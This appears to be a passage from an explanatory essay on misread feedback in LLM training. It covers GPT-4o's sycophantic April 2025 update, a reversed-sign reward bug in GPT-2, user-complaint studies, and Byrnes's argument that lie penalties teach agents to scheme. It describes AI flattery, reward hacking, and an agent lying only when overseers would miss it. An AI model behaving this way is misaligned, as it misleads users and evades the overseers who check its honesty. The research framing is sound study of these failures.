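*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a different risk, that a reward model will occasionally give an answer an enormous score by mistake. Suppose an answer scores 10,000 and originally has a one-in-a-million probability. Raising that probability to 1% adds 100 to the average score, but adds only about 0.08 to the KL penalty before multiplying by β. Rényi divergence of order 2, which increases more sharply when rare answers become much more likely, is about 4.6 for the same change. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the possible gain from such scores finite in cases where a KL limit can fail to do so. In their experiments, it also kept the learned scores closer to the true rewards. CVaR gives no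 extra credit for an inflated score while the answer remains rare, but it doesn't count the answer as bad either.

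## Deployed systems: feedback that was misread

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025, it released a version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on these ratings. It withdrew that version within days because it flattered users.

### The GPT-4o update

The new version reached users on 24 and 25 April. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to make answers seem better without improving them. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

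OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score each answer during training, and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users. OpenAI is more certain about some parts of this account than others.

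| Question | What OpenAI states | What OpenAI suspects |
|---|---|---|
| What did the update add to the rewards? | A signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data | – |
| How did the changes combine? | Each had looked beneficial on its own | Together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check |
| Did thumbs data favour flattery? | User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers | It probably amplified the shift |
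| Did memory contribute? | It makes sycophancy worse in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect | It may have played a part |

OpenAI's two statements also differ slightly on thumbs data. The first and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes it as part of how the company normally trains its models, while the later account calls it an addition. Both could be true if earlier models used the data differently.

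OpenAI doesn't give the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a quarter of the total weight, the frank answer wins by 0.725 to 0.6. If a second new signal gives the same scores as the thumbs signal and also gets a quarter of the weight, leaving half for the primary signal, the flattering answer wins by 0.7 to 0.65.

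Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of behaviour and ability and gave the update to a small number of users. Both results looked good. But OpenAI's measures in user trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups would probably do well even if its answers were worse. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

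OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The statements contain no evidence on how well these plans worked. OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it did not say that it would stop using this data.

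### A reversed sign

An earlier failure at OpenAI had a simpler cause. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write positive, happy continuations of passages from books. People chose the happiest of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Training maximised the reward model's score r minus the usual KL penalty for drifting from the original model, which wrote fluently.

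While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, because the reward includes the KL penalty and flipping it rewards the model for drifting from the original model. But the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty itself. Ziegler and colleagues' brief description makes sense if the two flips cancelled out for the penalty and reversed only r, the rest of the reward.

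| What training maximises | Expected result |
|---|---|
| r − KL penalty (as intended) | Fluent, happy text |
| −r + KL penalty (whole reward flipped) | Incoherent text |
| −r − KL penalty (KL penalty flipped twice) | Fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible |

The instructions had told people to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. Because the reward was reversed, the model learned to write only explicit text, however innocent the opening. People had given their feedback correctly, and the more clearly it marked the worst answers, the more precisely the reversed reward trained the model to produce them.

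The researchers were asleep during the run, so nobody stopped it, and they noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest a mechanism like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. The people rating the text could then halt training, provided they saw new samples during the run.

A less obvious misreading occurred in the same research, when Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% and 96% of the time, respectively. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source in 98% and 71% of cases. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are quick to check, so some raters may have been rewarding summaries for being easy to verify. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to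 describe what is wrong with a summary instead of rating it.

### Complaints in real conversations

Chatbot users often describe what is wrong with a response without being asked. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such comments in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who used OpenAI's models for free in return for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS comes mostly from people comparing models.

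In one study, researchers labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations. Users' second messages contained feedback in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of 74 LMSYS ones. Most feedback was negative, and praise was rare. Users rephrased their request, said that the answer was wrong, explained how to correct it, or asked for missing details. These figures overstate how often users complain, because they leave out people who were satisfied with the first answer and left. The LMSYS conversations also came from an earlier study that had selected conversations containing feedback.

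Refusals explain few of the complaints. They made up about 2.5% of the sampled answers in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat, and were about as common before praise as before criticism. However, the models dated mostly from 2023, and a program picked out the feedback for this larger analysis. It found only 36% of the messages that Liu and colleagues had themselves labeled as containing feedback.

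Praise can be misleading too. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read some of them and found users thanking a model for complying with requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. A program that rewards every praised answer would reinforce that compliance.

To test whether such feedback helps in training, they tried several methods on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. One was KTO, with praise as the good label and criticism as the bad one. The other methods trained the models to imitate new answers from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, which wrote them either with or without seeing the user's criticism. The table gives the results for WildChat. MT-Bench contains short questions, and WildBench contains longer, more detailed ones.

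| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and criticism | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

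Using the content of complaints gave the best results on short questions, but on detailed ones it did much worse than imitating the stronger model's answers to random requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model learns from complaints to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when a request already spells everything out.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model insert errors, such as removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user, not just inactive ones. Another model then revised each answer, with or without feedback explaining the correction. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without.

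They then looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the error and the other had not. A stronger model judging the two should always have preferred the corrected answer, but for Gemini's revisions it did so only 54.6% of the time. Otherwise it chose the faulty answer or called a tie. Errors that a model cannot find without help also seem to be hard for similar models to detect when judging. Since Liu and colleagues also used a language model as judge, their results may understate the value of feedback.

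Feedback also raised Gemini's success rate from 70% to 89% on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. This evidence is weaker because success meant addressing the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read it. The automatic verdicts also agreed with a person's only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect feedback to help in training as well, but they tested it only for revising single answers.

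### What a thumbs-down leaves out

Unlike a written complaint, a thumbs-down can't include a reason. If a user asks a chatbot about putting her savings into a friend's restaurant and gives the answer a thumbs-down, she could have any of several reasons.

| Her objection | What the developer should change |
|---|---|
| The answer gets the loan's interest rate wrong | Correct the figure |
| It warns her, accurately, that she could lose everything | Nothing, or only how gently it warns her |
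| It refuses to discuss investments | Answer, if the question is harmless |
| It gives good advice in a condescending tone | Keep the advice and change the tone |

She may mean the penalty as a message, like the people who trained virtual dogs, but the number used in training is the same in all four cases.

A user's complaint may also apply only to that user. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model classified only 47.9% of the complaints they collected as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications.

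Even so, a bare "this is wrong" helps somewhat. In the experiment with inserted errors, it raised the share of errors that Gemini fixed by 3.4 percentage points and the share that Qwen fixed by 10.3, about a third of the benefit of a full explanation. But every answer in that experiment contained an error, so it didn't test whether the models could distinguish a valid correction from an objection to an unwelcome truth.

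Thumbs-downs can teach a model to flatter users even when most of them point to real faults. Suppose users ask 900 factual questions and 100 questions about their own plans. The model gets 90 of the factual questions wrong, and users give 80 of those answers a thumbs-down. It answers half of the personal questions frankly and half with false reassurance, and users give a thumbs-down to 20 of the frank answers and 2 of the reassuring ones. About 80% of all the thumbs-downs point to a real fault. But on personal questions, frank answers get ten times as many thumbs-downs as falsely reassuring ones, so training on this feedback teaches the model to give false reassurance.

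### A penalty for lying, or for being caught

Users would mark down false reassurances too if they could always recognise them. Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues more broadly that a developer can penalise only the lies that a person or program detects, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for being caught lying. He expects a sufficiently capable agent to learn to follow rules except when it can get away with breaking them.

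Suppose an agent gains 1 from each lie but loses 5 if caught, and its overseers catch 90% of lies. If the agent cannot tell which lies they will catch, each lie is worth 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 on average, so its best strategy is never to lie. If it can tell, the lies they would catch are worth −4 and the lies they would miss are worth +1, so its best strategy is to tell only the lies they would miss. A larger penalty would not change this strategy, because the penalty never applies to those lies.

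Developers could set traps in which an agent seems able to break a rule undetected, and penalise it for trying. Byrnes compares such an agent to a prisoner who is punished for several failed escapes. The prisoner learns more about how guards catch people, but would still leave if the guards were gone and the door was open.

His argument is mainly about future systems that plan ahead much as people do. He does not expect today's RLHF to produce this kind of scheming, because language models get most of their abilities from earlier training on text and their rewards cover only short tasks. He also excludes obvious lies, which developers know how to train away. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, so it is not an example of the hidden behaviour he predicts.

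The strongest reply appears in the comments on *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*. A reader whom Byrnes credits as Rohin points out that overseers can miss some lies as long as the agent cannot systematically exploit their mistakes. In the example, overseers catch nine lies in ten, and an agent that cannot tell which one they will miss has no reason to lie. Rohin also objects that Byrnes assumes a nearly perfect deceiver but flawed overseers, and that a long-term plot earns no reward if training only rewards what happens over a short period.

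Byrnes rewrote parts of his post in response. He accepts that AI assistants might keep an agent of similar ability from going too far, but maintains that the agent would still want to break rules if it were certain it wouldn't be caught. This narrower claim is hard to test, because such an agent would behave well whenever it might be observed. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar point, that a model may be truthful only because it recognises that it is being tested.

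In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes considers rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking as well as what it does. He compares them to pride, which people can feel when nobody is watching by imagining a friend's approval. Another reader of the earlier post objects that an agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity too, and Byrnes partly agrees.

### Rates and causes

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but its withdrawal of one update doesn't show how often such updates fail, because the public learns mainly about failures that users notice and developers choose to explain. A smaller shift towards flattery might have stayed in the product.

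The episode shows that a model trained partly on thumbs data can pass a developer's tests and still flatter users. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the thumbs data was responsible. To separate the effects of user feedback, memory and fresher data, OpenAI would have to train and compare up to eight versions, one for each combination of the three, and it reported no such comparison. The cause of the GPT-2 failure is much clearer, but a single bug doesn't show how often developers reverse a sign by mistake.
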